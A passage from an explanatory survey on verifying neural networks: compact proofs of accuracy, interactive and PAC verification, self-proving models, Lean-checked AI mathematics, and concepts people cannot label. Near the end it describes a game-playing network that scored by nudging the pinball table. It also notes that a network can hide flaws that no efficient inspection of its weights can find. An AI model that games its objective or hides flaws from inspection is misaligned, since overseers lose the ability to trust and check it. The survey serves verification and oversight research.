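A trained network usually contains several such circuits and follows them only approximately. To find out how much the approximation matters, Wu and colleagues wrote a program called a verifier. It takes a network's weights and an explanation of them, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. It works in four steps:

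1. **Build an idealised network.** The explanation states which circuit each unit belongs to. The verifier uses this to build a network that follows those circuits exactly.
2. **Find its margin.** For each input, the margin is the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds the best wrong answer's score in the idealised network.
3. **Bound the distance to the real network.** The verifier calculates how much any wrong answer could gain on the right one if we replaced the idealised network with the real one.
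4. **Count the inputs where the margin is larger than the distance.** On those inputs, the real network must give the right answer.

For example, suppose the idealised network scores the right answer 10 and the best wrong answer 7, a margin of 3. If the real network raises wrong scores by at most 1.2 and lowers the right score by at most 0.8, a wrong answer can gain at most 2 on the right one, so the right answer still scores highest.

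Testing the network directly means calculating 120 scores for each of 14,400 pairs. The verifier avoids most of this work because the idealised network's score for a candidate depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer, just as a score for modular addition might depend only on z − x − y. Every pair therefore has the same 120 scores, although they belong to different candidates, and a single run gives the margin for every pair. An inequality similarly reduces the work in the third step.

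The verifier doesn't have to trust the explanation, because it uses the explanation only to choose an idealised network and then measures that network's distance from the actual weights. If the explanation describes the wrong algorithm, the idealised network will give wrong answers or be far from the real one, so few inputs will pass the final step. A false explanation can therefore lower the bound but can't raise it above the true accuracy. This property, called soundness, allows the verifier to accept explanations from an untrusted prover, such as a careless researcher or another AI system.

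The observer still has to trust the mathematical argument that the verifier is sound. The proof also treats the network's arithmetic as exact, so applying it to a running network requires assuming that rounding doesn't change which answer scores highest.

### What the rival accounts could prove

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the permutations of five objects. Testing one network on every pair took 2.20 seconds on average, while the verifier took 0.75 seconds. The verifier proved that accuracy was at least 95% for 45% of the networks. For about half of the networks, it proved only a lower bound of 0%, which holds for any network. The account of Stander and colleagues gave a bound of 0% for every network, and the account of Chughtai and colleagues gave no useful bound either.

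Direct testing showed that the networks' average accuracy was 100%, so the zeros reflect gaps in the proofs. The researchers found that the new explanation didn't hold in many of the networks with poor bounds. In some, the units of one circuit didn't all have the same numbers for the places, and in others, some of the expected units were missing. Leaving out all 45 networks with either problem raised the average bound from 50.4% to 91.7%.

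A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, because a verifier based on a badly wrong description could hardly prove so much so quickly. A bound of 0% is much weaker evidence against an explanation, because somebody has to translate the explanation into a verifier, and the verifier assumes the worst wherever the explanation leaves something open. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier for the rival account may have assumed more than it needed to. Their results therefore show how much each account explained as they translated it, not that the earlier observations were false.

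Interventions had been less informative. Stander and colleagues altered the networks' internal activity and found effects consistent with their account. But when Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network that the account could not fit, the results were also consistent with it.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes such proofs more generally as a way to assess how accurate and how simple an explanation is. But the proof certifies only the network's accuracy. The claim that the network's answers come from a particular algorithm is still an inference from how short and tight the proof is.

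#### Adding areas under a curve

The ReLU units are usually the hardest part to summarise, because each one switches on for some inputs and off for others. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shows how to summarise them in networks that have learned modular addition. These networks treat numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock, so they calculate with sines and cosines.

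A standard way to estimate the area under a curve is to fill it with narrow rectangles and add up their areas. Yip and colleagues showed that the layer of ReLU units does something similar, with each unit contributing one rectangle under a trigonometric curve. The exact area has a known formula, so an observer can bound the layer's error by checking how well the rectangles fit the curve, without trying every pair of numbers. This takes time proportional to the number of weights. Wu and colleagues suspect that some of their unexplained permutation networks use a similar approximation, which would account for the missing units.

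### The largest of four numbers

Compact proofs began with an even simpler task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 17 million, possible inputs.

The researchers studied one network closely and then confirmed that the others worked the same way. The network has a single attention step, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, so the largest number dominates the average, and the network copies it to the output. The order of the numbers has almost no effect.

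The team wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. The table gives the average results for four of them.

| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 2<sup>47</sup> (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic-time proof | 2<sup>25</sup> (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Shorter proof | 2<sup>21</sup> (2 million) | 70.2% |
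| Shorter proof without the averaging trick explained below | 2<sup>21</sup> (2 million) | 34.9% |

The cubic-time proof is named for its running time, which grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here 64. It checks only lists that contain at most three different numbers. Take the list 12, 50, 30, 41. The largest number is 50 and the last is 41, which matters because the network reads its answer from the last position. The proof checks lists made from 50, 41 and 12, and lists made from 50, 41 and 30. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original list right, roughly because attention takes an average, and a mixture of 12 and 30 can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone.

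This reduces the work by a factor of about four million. The bound falls by almost five percentage points because, after a failure on one of the simplified lists, the proof cannot count any list that depends on it as correct, even though the network may get many of those right.

The shorter proof also relies on attention depending mainly on a number's size. It treats all numbers well below the largest as a single case and assumes they interfere as much as any of them could. This shortens the proof by another factor of 16, but the worst case it assumes is now much worse than what usually happens.

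Much of the skill is in avoiding needlessly pessimistic bounds. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on y. When y is 1, the first part is 0 and the second is between 9 and 11. When y is 2, the first part is 10 and the second is between −1 and 1. Adding the lowest value of each part gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1, but those values come from different values of y. We can get a better bound by first moving the average of the second part for each y into the first part. The first part is then 10 for both values of y, and the remainder of the second is at least −1. The new bound is 9, the true minimum. The bottom two rows of the table show what this trick added to the real proof.

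For comparison, an observer could run the network on half of the lists. If all the answers were right, its accuracy on the full set would be at least 50%. In an interview with Filan (2025), *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross describes this relationship between work and accuracy as the baseline for a proof that uses no understanding. The cubic-time proof does far better than this baseline. Random testing of a few thousand lists could support a figure above 99%, but only at some level of confidence.

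The advantage over direct testing grows with the length of the list. With 20 numbers instead of four, there would be about 10<sup>36</sup> possible lists, far too many to test. The number of operations in the cubic-time proof grows only with the square of the length, so it would be about 25 times as large as for four numbers, although the accuracy the proof establishes might be lower.

This computation only checks a proof. Finding one took months of human research, or at least a detailed study of the network, and the proof's length does not include that time. Gross and colleagues say that the proofs did not lead them to any qualitatively new insight about the network. But they found that the bound tended to be tighter when the explanation fitted a network better, even among proofs of similar length.

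### Why noise compounds

Gross and colleagues identify "noise", meaning everything in the weights that the explanation leaves out, as the main obstacle to proofs about longer and deeper networks. The noise may have little effect when the network runs, but a proof has to allow for the worst effect it could have.

Suppose a unit receives 100 small contributions that the explanation doesn't cover, and each is either 1 or −1. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and their total is typically around 10. A proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a total of 100. If 100 such totals then feed into a unit in the next layer, the typical result is about 100, but the proof has to allow for 10,000.

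This happened even in the one-layer networks that find the largest number. The weights that control attention form a product of four matrices. In that product, one simple pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next, so an approximation that keeps only this pattern has a small error. To avoid multiplying the matrices, the researchers tried approximating each one separately. They then had to assume that the four errors would combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof no longer gave a useful guarantee about accuracy.

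An observer could show that the noise cancels by calculating it exactly, but the proof was meant to avoid that calculation. Gross told Filan that one remedy is to train the network further so that useless noise disappears. This won't remove noise that has an important function elsewhere in the network. To handle that noise, he suggests rearranging the network so that parts which happen not to interfere on average avoid interfering in a systematic way that takes little computation to check. He had not yet found anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle.

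The Alignment Research Center, which funded the project, was more pessimistic. It considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal, because a proof must account for every interaction between a network's parts, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. Proving that something has no hidden structure is notoriously hard. For example, every digit seems to appear equally often in the decimal expansion of π, but no one has proved it.

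The disagreement depends partly on whether the observer may change the network. An observer who can train it to be easier to verify may be able to remove much of the noise that training would otherwise leave. If the network is already finished and can't be changed, the observer has to verify it with that noise in place.

### Attempts with language models

People write proofs for toy networks by hand, with a separate argument for each task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a network trained to describe another network's activity at many layers with a single list of features. The same method can turn any such description into a proof.

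The recipe follows the error through the network one layer at a time:

error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error from this layer.

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 3 for every layer, ten layers could turn an error of 0.01 into one of about 590, even if no layer added errors of its own. On a language model with 33 million weights, trained to write children's stories, the method gave useful bounds within a single layer of ReLU-type units but not for the whole model.

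Much of the new error comes from features that act on the same unit, because the proof can't treat them separately. The researchers trained crosscoders to avoid such overlaps. When they kept only the strongest feature at each unit, the new crosscoders preserved about 60% of the layer's performance, compared with 10% for ordinary ones. This makes a proof easier, but the paper doesn't yet provide one.

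Other researchers limit the claim to inputs close to a given sentence. The study of Claude's arithmetic described earlier relied on a replacement model, and such an explanation is only as good as the match between the replacement and the original. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove limits on the mismatch. They take a sentence and build a region of network activity that covers the versions made by replacing words with synonyms. A program then proves that the replacement's output differs from the real layer's by at most a certain amount anywhere in that region.

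For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the proven limit on the mismatch was large and grew in later layers, arguably until the features no longer had a meaningful interpretation. Attacks that searched for bad cases also found larger mismatches in later layers, so the increase wasn't only due to weak proofs. Retraining the replacement for one layer reduced the proven limit by about 90%. Even then, the proof could guarantee only that two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features would remain among the strongest when the words changed. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next word 21% of the time when one word was replaced with a synonym.

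Ladner and Althoff could not yet follow a region of inputs through an entire language model, so they built a separate region at each layer from examples of that layer's activity. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does follow attention mechanisms across layers, but only up to four, in a small artificial transformer.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) changed the network to make it easier to verify. He started with a model about the size of GPT-2, removed a step that is hard to analyse, and replaced the attention heads he needed with short programs. He then isolated a small circuit that decides which quotation mark should close a quotation. An automatic solver proved that the circuit gave the expected results on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, that it needed each of its three connections, and that small disturbances to its final activity would not change the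 result.

Running the circuit on the 1,280 prompts would also have shown whether its answers were right, so the solver mainly adds the guarantee about disturbances, which cover infinitely many cases. The proof concerns the modified model and covers only the listed prompts.

### Limits on any method of proof

Better explanations won't make every network easy to verify. A network of ReLU units can imitate any logical circuit, because if a and b are each 0 or 1, then

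- NOT a = 1 − a;
- a AND b = ReLU(a + b − 1);
- a OR b = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b).

A program that could always tell whether a ReLU network ever outputs 1 could therefore do the same for any logical circuit. Every known method for solving the circuit problem takes exponentially long on some circuits. Guy Katz and colleagues published a hardness result of this kind for ReLU networks in 2017. For models that accept inputs of unlimited length, some questions of this kind are undecidable, which means no program can answer them correctly in every case.

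A good explanation can help an observer find a proof, so it also matters whether a short proof exists. An input that causes a network to make a mistake is a short proof of that mistake, but there may be no comparably short proof that a network makes none. Most computer scientists believe that no proof system has short proofs for all true statements of this kind (that is, that NP and coNP are different). If they are right, some networks are correct on every input but have no short proof of it.

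This is a statement about the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier. They got their abilities through training, so their weights may contain a reason for everything surprising they do. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this hope into a mathematical conjecture. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For instance, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, we would expect an explanation.

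The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn a string of 3n bits into another string of the same length in such a way that one can always recover the input. Say that a circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2<sup>2n</sup> inputs of this form. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have about one chance in 2<sup>n</sup> of producing such an output, and the probability that none did would be roughly

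(1 − 2<sup>−n</sup>)<sup>2<sup>2n</sup></sup> ≈ e<sup>−2<sup>n</sup></sup>.

For n = 10, we would expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of finding none is less than one in 10<sup>444</sup>. Yet some circuits have the property for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones, so it never produces the forbidden ending.

Under the conjecture, there is an efficient verifier that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice. For every circuit with property P, some advice makes the verifier accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does. The advice would describe the structure that makes the coincidence unsurprising. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which few people believe. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, with one further plausible assumption, the conjecture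 implies stronger versions of itself.

Even if the conjecture is true, the verifier's acceptance would not prove that a trained network has the property. The verifier may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as it does so for few random circuits, and a trained network is not a random circuit. The conjecture also doesn't give a method for finding the advice.

#### Estimates instead of proofs

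The Alignment Research Center is looking for explanations of this weaker kind, which it calls heuristic. A heuristic explanation makes a best guess by assuming that unexplained parts are unrelated, instead of assuming the worst about them as a proof does. Noise then cancels in the estimate, as it usually does in the network. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, this approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. But the estimate can be too high, and it may have to change when somebody points out a connection that the explanation left out.

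The organisation compares heuristic explanations by counting the bits of surprise they leave. Its example is a circuit with eight inputs that outputs "true" in all 256 cases. Without an explanation, each case is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so the total is 256 bits. The last gate is an "or", which is true three quarters of the time for random inputs. Describing this takes one bit and reduces the total to about 107. One half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the other, so the output is "A or not A", which is always true. Describing this takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise, so the best explanation in this case is also a proof.

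Larger examples have been harder to find. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports good progress on estimating the average behaviour of networks with random weights. But it says ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of a network with structure that somebody has to point out, and that continued failure to find one it does understand would be "a huge red flag".

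Cryptographic results also show that, under widely accepted assumptions, a network can contain flaws that no efficient inspection of its weights can find. The organisation therefore plans to record structure as it forms during training, so the observer would need access to the training process as well as the finished weights.

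## Asking the model to prove its answers

Proving something about a network's weights takes the observer a lot of work. An untrusted prover, such as the developer who trained the model or the model itself, can do most of this work if the observer can detect false claims.

### Interactive proofs

Suppose you can't tell red from green, and a friend claims that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. You hold one in each hand, put your hands behind your back, and decide at random whether to swap the balls. Then you show them again and ask whether you did. Your friend can always tell if the colours differ. Otherwise your friend can only guess, and will guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. Twenty right answers in a row are therefore very strong evidence that the colours differ, even though you can't see the difference.

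This is a simple interactive proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. An interactive proof has to meet two conditions:

- **Completeness.** An honest prover can convince the observer of any true claim.
- **Soundness.** Whatever the prover does, the observer accepts a false claim with at most a small probability, called the soundness error.

Soundness has to hold even if the prover has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how the observer checks. But the prover must not be able to predict the observer's random choices. If you swapped the balls every second turn, your friend could learn the pattern.

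Adi Shamir later proved that an interactive proof exists for every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether a given network adds every pair of eight-digit numbers correctly, since a program can try the pairs one at a time and reuse the same memory. In principle, a prover could convince an observer who has the weights that the network is right on every pair, and the observer would need to do only modest work. But in the general protocol, the honest prover does at least as much work as trying every pair. Researchers therefore look for claims that an honest prover can also prove efficiently.

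### Checking a model that someone else trained

*Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) describes a buyer and a seller of AI models. The seller supposedly collected a lot of good data and trained a good model on it. The buyer tries the model and finds that it is right 80% of the time. If the data are noisy, that may be the best anyone could achieve. Otherwise, a competitor may have a model that is right 99% of the time.

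A cryptographic proof that the seller ran the promised training program would not show that the model is good. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* that the seller may have used poor data, and that training can produce a poor model even when everything runs as promised. They propose that the seller prove something about the resulting model instead.

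Their definition, PAC verification, takes its name from "probably approximately correct", the standard theory of learning from random examples. Let L(h) be the fraction of cases that a rule h gets wrong on some distribution, and let L(H) be the lowest error that any rule in a class H can achieve. The observer wants a rule that satisfies

L(h) ≤ α × L(H) + ε.

The rule is nearly as good as the best in the class when α = 1, and makes at most about twice as many errors as the best when α = 2. If the prover is honest, the observer must obtain such a rule with probability at least 1 − δ. The observer may reject when the prover is dishonest, but the probability that it accepts a rule that breaks the inequality must be at most δ. Both the observer and the honest prover must be efficient.

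If the class contains a perfect rule, as it does for addition, L(H) is zero and the random testing described earlier is enough. Verification is harder when no rule in the class is perfect, because the observer then has to know that none of the other rules in the class would do much better.

#### A proof that no cut-off does much better

Suppose a rule has to predict from a blood reading whether a patient has a disease. The class contains every cut-off, and the prediction is "ill" for readings at or above it. The protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues then works like this:

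1. The seller proposes a cut-off of 60 and claims that 5% of all patients are ill but have readings below 60, while another 5% are healthy but have readings of 60 or more.
2. The buyer draws a random sample of patients with confirmed diagnoses and checks both figures.
3. If the figures are about right, the buyer accepts the cut-off.

This rule is wrong for 10% of patients. Any lower cut-off would still misclassify the healthy patients with readings of 60 or more, who are 5% of all patients, and any higher one would still miss the ill patients with readings below 60, who are another 5%. Every cut-off is therefore wrong for at least 5% of patients, so the seller's error rate is at most twice the lowest possible. The buyer can conclude this without trying any other cut-off.

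Raising the cut-off increases the number of missed patients and reduces the number of false alarms, so an honest seller can find the right cut-off by raising it gradually until the two numbers are equal. Goldwasser and colleagues call these two numbers a "certificate of loss", although the guarantee holds only at the confidence level of the buyer's sample.

A single cut-off takes few examples to learn, so the buyer saves few by checking the seller's instead. The buyer saves more when there are d groups of patients and each needs its own cut-off. Learning all the cut-offs takes a number of examples proportional to d, while checking the seller's figures takes only about √d, apart from a logarithmic factor. With 10,000 groups, √d is 100, so the buyer may see no patients from most of the groups.

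This is possible because the buyer tests whether the sample as a whole fits the claimed figures, rather than estimating each figure separately. The buyer can, for example, count how often two patients fall into the same category. These matches start to appear when the sample size is around the square root of the number of categories, which is why a room of 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. Without a seller's figures to test, the buyer would need almost d examples just to estimate how good the best set of cut-offs is.

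### Where a prover helps

A prover can also supply data that the observer can't get. Suppose the observer has only random labelled examples, but the prover can get the label of any input it chooses. Choosing inputs makes it much easier to find a rule such as "the parity of some unknown subset of the bits", because flipping a bit changes the label only if that bit is in the subset. Researchers believe that finding the subset from random examples alone is hard when some of the labels are wrong.

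In a second protocol from Goldwasser and colleagues, the observer asks the prover to label a list of inputs and mixes in inputs from the random sample, whose labels it already knows. The prover can't tell which inputs these are, so a prover who lies often enough to affect the result will probably mislabel one of them in some round, and the observer will reject. The protocol works for functions that combine a small number of parities, when all inputs are equally likely.

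For some classes of rules, a prover doesn't help. One example is a class of randomly chosen rules that each assign "no" to exactly half of a large set of cases, when the correct label is always "yes". The best rule is the one whose "no" half comes up least often. To check that a proposed rule is nearly the best, the observer has to find out which cases are common. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this check takes about as many examples as learning does, whatever data the prover has.

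Later work has extended the list of classes where the observer does save examples. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2022) extends the definition to other kinds of statistical analysis. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2024) studies rules that depend on only k of the input's bits. The observer needs a number of random examples proportional to 2<sup>k</sup>, regardless of the input's length. The paper also shows why the honest prover has to be efficient. With unlimited computing power, a fixed number of labelled examples would be enough for any class, and the definition would no longer separate easy classes from hard ones.

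*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, July 2026) connects PAC verification to a weaker way of comparing distributions. Checking that strings of n bits are uniformly random normally takes about 2<sup>n/2</sup> samples, or about 10<sup>15</sup> for n = 100. An observer needs far fewer to detect only the differences that some rule in a limited class could detect. Bun and colleagues use such tests to build verification protocols that work for any distribution, for rules made of several intervals or rectangles. For a related kind of verification, they also prove a lower bound that rises with how well the class can fit random labels.

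A successful protocol of this kind certifies, with confidence 1 − δ, that the rule's error on one distribution is close to the lowest error of any rule in one class. The rule may still be wrong often if every rule in the class is. As with random testing, its errors may fall on the cases that matter most. The protocol also doesn't examine how the answers are produced.

### A proof with every answer

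A buyer who knows that a model is right 99% of the time still can't tell whether a particular answer is wrong. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) address this by training a "self-proving" model to prove each answer to a fixed checking program. A person writes the program and proves that it is sound, so only the model needs training.

Their example is the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. Given 212 and 159, the model answers 53 and adds the numbers 1 and −1, which stand for the equation

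1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53.

The observer checks the equation and that 53 divides both numbers (212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53). The division shows that 53 is a common divisor. The equation shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, and so can't be greater than 53.

Wrong answers fail at least one of the two checks:

| Claimed answer | Does it divide both numbers? | Is it a multiple of 212 plus a multiple of 159? |
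|---|---|---|
| 53 | yes | yes, 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 |
| 1 | yes | no, all such sums are multiples of 53 |
| 106 | no, it doesn't divide 159 | yes, 2 × 212 − 2 × 159 |
| 51 | no, it divides neither | no |

Every correct answer has a proof of this form, by Bézout's identity. For 46 and 39, whose greatest common divisor is 1, the equation is −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = 1. The soundness error is zero, so a proof that passes guarantees that the answer is correct. The observer needs two multiplications, an addition and two divisions, and no knowledge of the model. Self-testing needs no prover and can show that a model is right on most inputs, but this check verifies the particular answer the user received.

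#### Learning to write the proofs

Amit and colleagues trained small transformers with 6.3 million weights on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In transcript learning, the model imitates correct proofs. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model writes its own proofs and is trained to produce more like the ones that the checking program accepts. A third method adds steps of Euclid's algorithm to the proofs that the model imitates. The algorithm uses repeated division to find both the divisor and the equation.

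| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with Euclid's steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, 38.5% of the answers were right but had no valid proof, so the user would have to discard them or take them on trust. The reinforcement learning run took more than a month on one graphics processor, while training with Euclid's steps took just over an hour and gave a better result. Each model handled only this one task.

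These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a widely used way of training large language models, as an implementation of their feedback method. But a checker used only in training doesn't certify any answer the model gives later. To have an answer certified, the model has to supply a proof with it, and somebody has to check the proof.

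### What the proofs leave open about the model

A valid proof for 212 and 159 doesn't show that the model has the concept of a greatest common divisor. A table of stored answers and equations would pass the same check, and so would a model that hands the problem to an ordinary program. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the model will be right about the next pair of numbers, although if the model is wrong, the observer will notice that there is no valid proof.

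Other results from the experiment give some mixed evidence about the method the models used. Euclid's algorithm works in any number base, but the models did slightly better, by a few percentage points, in bases with more prime factors. In base 10, the last digit shows whether 2 or 5 divides a number, and in base 210 (2 × 3 × 5 × 7) it also shows whether 3 or 7 does. Some of the answers may therefore have come from digit patterns. But models trained on only the first few of Euclid's steps also proved answers that require more steps, so they weren't just carrying out the steps in their training data.

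A correct proof may also depend heavily on the checker. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) shows that checking single steps can exponentially improve weak generators of proofs. For example, a generator that proposes a correct next step half the time would complete a ten-step proof alone about once in a thousand attempts. With a checker that immediately rejects each wrong step, it would need about 20 proposals in total. The proof is equally valid either way, but one produced with the checker is weak evidence that the generator could have produced it alone.

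The proof may even come from a different model. Training a model to give checkable answers can make it less accurate, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes that one model solve the problem and a second turn the solution into a checkable proof of the same answer. This makes sense for checking answers, but an observer who wants to know how the first model reached its answer would be reading the second model's account.

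#### When nobody can write the checker

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a provably sound checking program, so researchers train the checker too. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) trains a prover and a checker against each other. The resulting protocol may make the checker's decisions more reliable even if the protocol is not mathematically sound.

A learned checker can be sound if the observer knows that a finite list of candidate checkers includes a correct one. This is a strong assumption, of the same kind as a limit on a model's number of states. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), the observer uses examples to eliminate some of the candidates, then accepts a piece of reasoning only if all the remaining candidates accept it. The correct checker always remains, so faulty reasoning never passes.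 Good reasoning may be rejected, and the number of examples needed to make this rare grows in proportion to the length of the list.

Language models and people are easier to find than sound checkers, but they make mistakes. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), two openly available models graded the same mathematical proofs repeatedly. The share of proofs on which all of a model's grades agreed fell steadily as the number of gradings rose to seven. Unanimity always gets harder with more grades, but a sound checker with zero error would never accept a faulty proof. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes a checker that carries out every check exactly, which no person does.

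### Machine-checked mathematics

In Lean, a programming language for proofs, the author writes a statement and every step of its proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The same kernel works for number theory, geometry and any other subject that mathematicians have translated into Lean.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company has not named the model or published its prompts. Outsiders can't query the model or read its weights. They can still check the Lean proofs with Lean's kernel, which doesn't require knowing what the model has learned.

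Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof so far. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others. Lean's kernel would reject a step that depended on a wrong sign. For results without a Lean proof, readers have to rely on human experts, and OpenAI warns that some of these results could contain errors.

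A Lean proof also has to prove the right statement. In the system *Gödel's Poetry* (2025), one model translates an English claim, such as "if m is even and n is even, then m+n is even", into Lean. A program checks that the translation is well formed, and another model looks for a proof. If the first model had written m × n instead of m + n, the translation would still be well formed and easy to prove, and the kernel would accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Somebody therefore has to compare the Lean statement with the English one, which is easy in this example but can require an expert for a research problem.

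### Whether checked proofs make verifying the concept unnecessary

An observer who only wants correct answers doesn't need to know whether the model has the concept, as long as each answer comes with a proof that passes a sound check. A mathematician can use a theorem with a Lean proof even if the model found it by luck. This is an advantage over the other methods because the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's size, training or behavior under test.

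For some tasks, the observer can get a guarantee for the whole domain. For example, the observer can ask the model to write an addition program and a Lean proof that the program is right for all whole numbers, instead of asking it for sums. The observer then runs the program and no longer needs the model. The proof is about a program that the model wrote to be easy to reason about, rather than about the model's weights. The correctness proofs for the small addition controllers described earlier serve the same purpose, although people checked most of those proofs.

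Whether the model has learned the concept still matters when an observer has to rely on it without a proof. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model. Nobody can tell from the published proofs which other problems the model would solve. A valid proof also doesn't show that a result is new or important. A developer who wants to know whether to trust the model's choice of problems, or its unproved suggestions, has to study the model or its track record.

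Many tasks offer no proof of this kind. Some, like the earlier example of deciding whether a network ever makes a mistake, have an exact target rule but no known short proof for each answer. Interactive proofs can help with such tasks only if an honest prover can do the necessary work.

Other tasks depend on facts outside the computer. Lean can check that a car's program brakes whenever its input includes a pedestrian, but it can't check that the network has correctly recognised the pedestrian in the camera image, which requires someone to look at the road. An observer can label any particular photograph as a husky or a wolf, but has no formal definition from which a proof could start. The same is true when judging whether a translation is faithful or advice is sound. The observer can still test a model's answers to such questions and examine its internal activity, but can't ask for a proof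 instead.

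## Concepts the observer cannot state in advance

An observer can test a model on a concept that nobody can define, such as "husky", as long as people can label the cases. Testing is harder when people can't label them, either because the concept is so vague that some cases have no right answer or because the model has found a concept that people lack.

Vague concepts are easier to deal with. Everyone would agree that a man of 200 centimetres is tall and a man of 150 centimetres is not, but people disagree about a man of 178 centimetres. An observer can write a target rule that requires "no" up to 170 centimetres and "yes" from 190, and accepts either answer in between. The earlier testing methods then work on the clear cases. Someone else might choose different limits, so the result holds only for the limits the observer chose.

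The observer can also find some mistakes between the limits. If a model classifies a man of 178 centimetres as tall and a man of 180 centimetres as not tall, it has made a mistake, wherever the line is. As in self-testing, the observer can find this mistake by comparing the model's answers, without knowing which answers are right.

### The actually smart Hans problem

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was reacting to subtle cues from its trainer. Researchers now use the horse's name for networks that do well by relying on something irrelevant, such as the snow behind the huskies.

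In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) argues that a network may succeed because it has found a real pattern that people can't easily recognise and have no concept for. Such a pattern holds across large amounts of data and is useful for prediction. Boge doubts that present networks have concepts in the full sense. He says they have "functional concept proxies", internal structures that function as a concept in some tasks but fail in others where a real concept would succeed.

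An observer who can't state the concept a model has learned can still check the model's answers if the right answers can be measured. In 2020, AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, was tested this way. Judges compared its predictions with shapes that scientists had measured, and didn't need to know how the program worked. In two thirds of the cases, the predictions were as accurate as the measurements.

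But the observer also needs to know whether the network will keep working in new conditions, and a clever Hans and a smart Hans can get the same test score. To tell them apart, someone has to guess what the network may rely on and then remove or change it. Boge describes a network that outscored people at a pinball video game. A map of what influenced its moves showed that it ignored the flippers, and further analysis showed that it scored by nudging the table. On a real machine, a few strong nudges would end the game. The researchers could diagnose this because they already knew what nudging was.

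Iten and colleagues (2020) trained a network to compress a pendulum's past positions into three numbers and predict its later positions from them. After training, one number tracked the strength of the damping, another tracked the spring constant, and the third hardly varied, although nobody had told the network about damping or springs. Boge points out that the researchers could interpret the numbers only because they already knew which quantities to compare them with. Someone who had never heard of damping would have seen a number that varied for no obvious reason. For the same reason, an observer can't train a probe to find a concept that nobody can label.

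Removing information has the same limitation, because the observer must already know what to remove. Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect a new particle in simulated data, then removed the information about the particle's mass. In one version of the task, the network's performance fell to chance, so it must have been relying on the mass. In another, they had to remove a second quantity as well before performance fell to chance.

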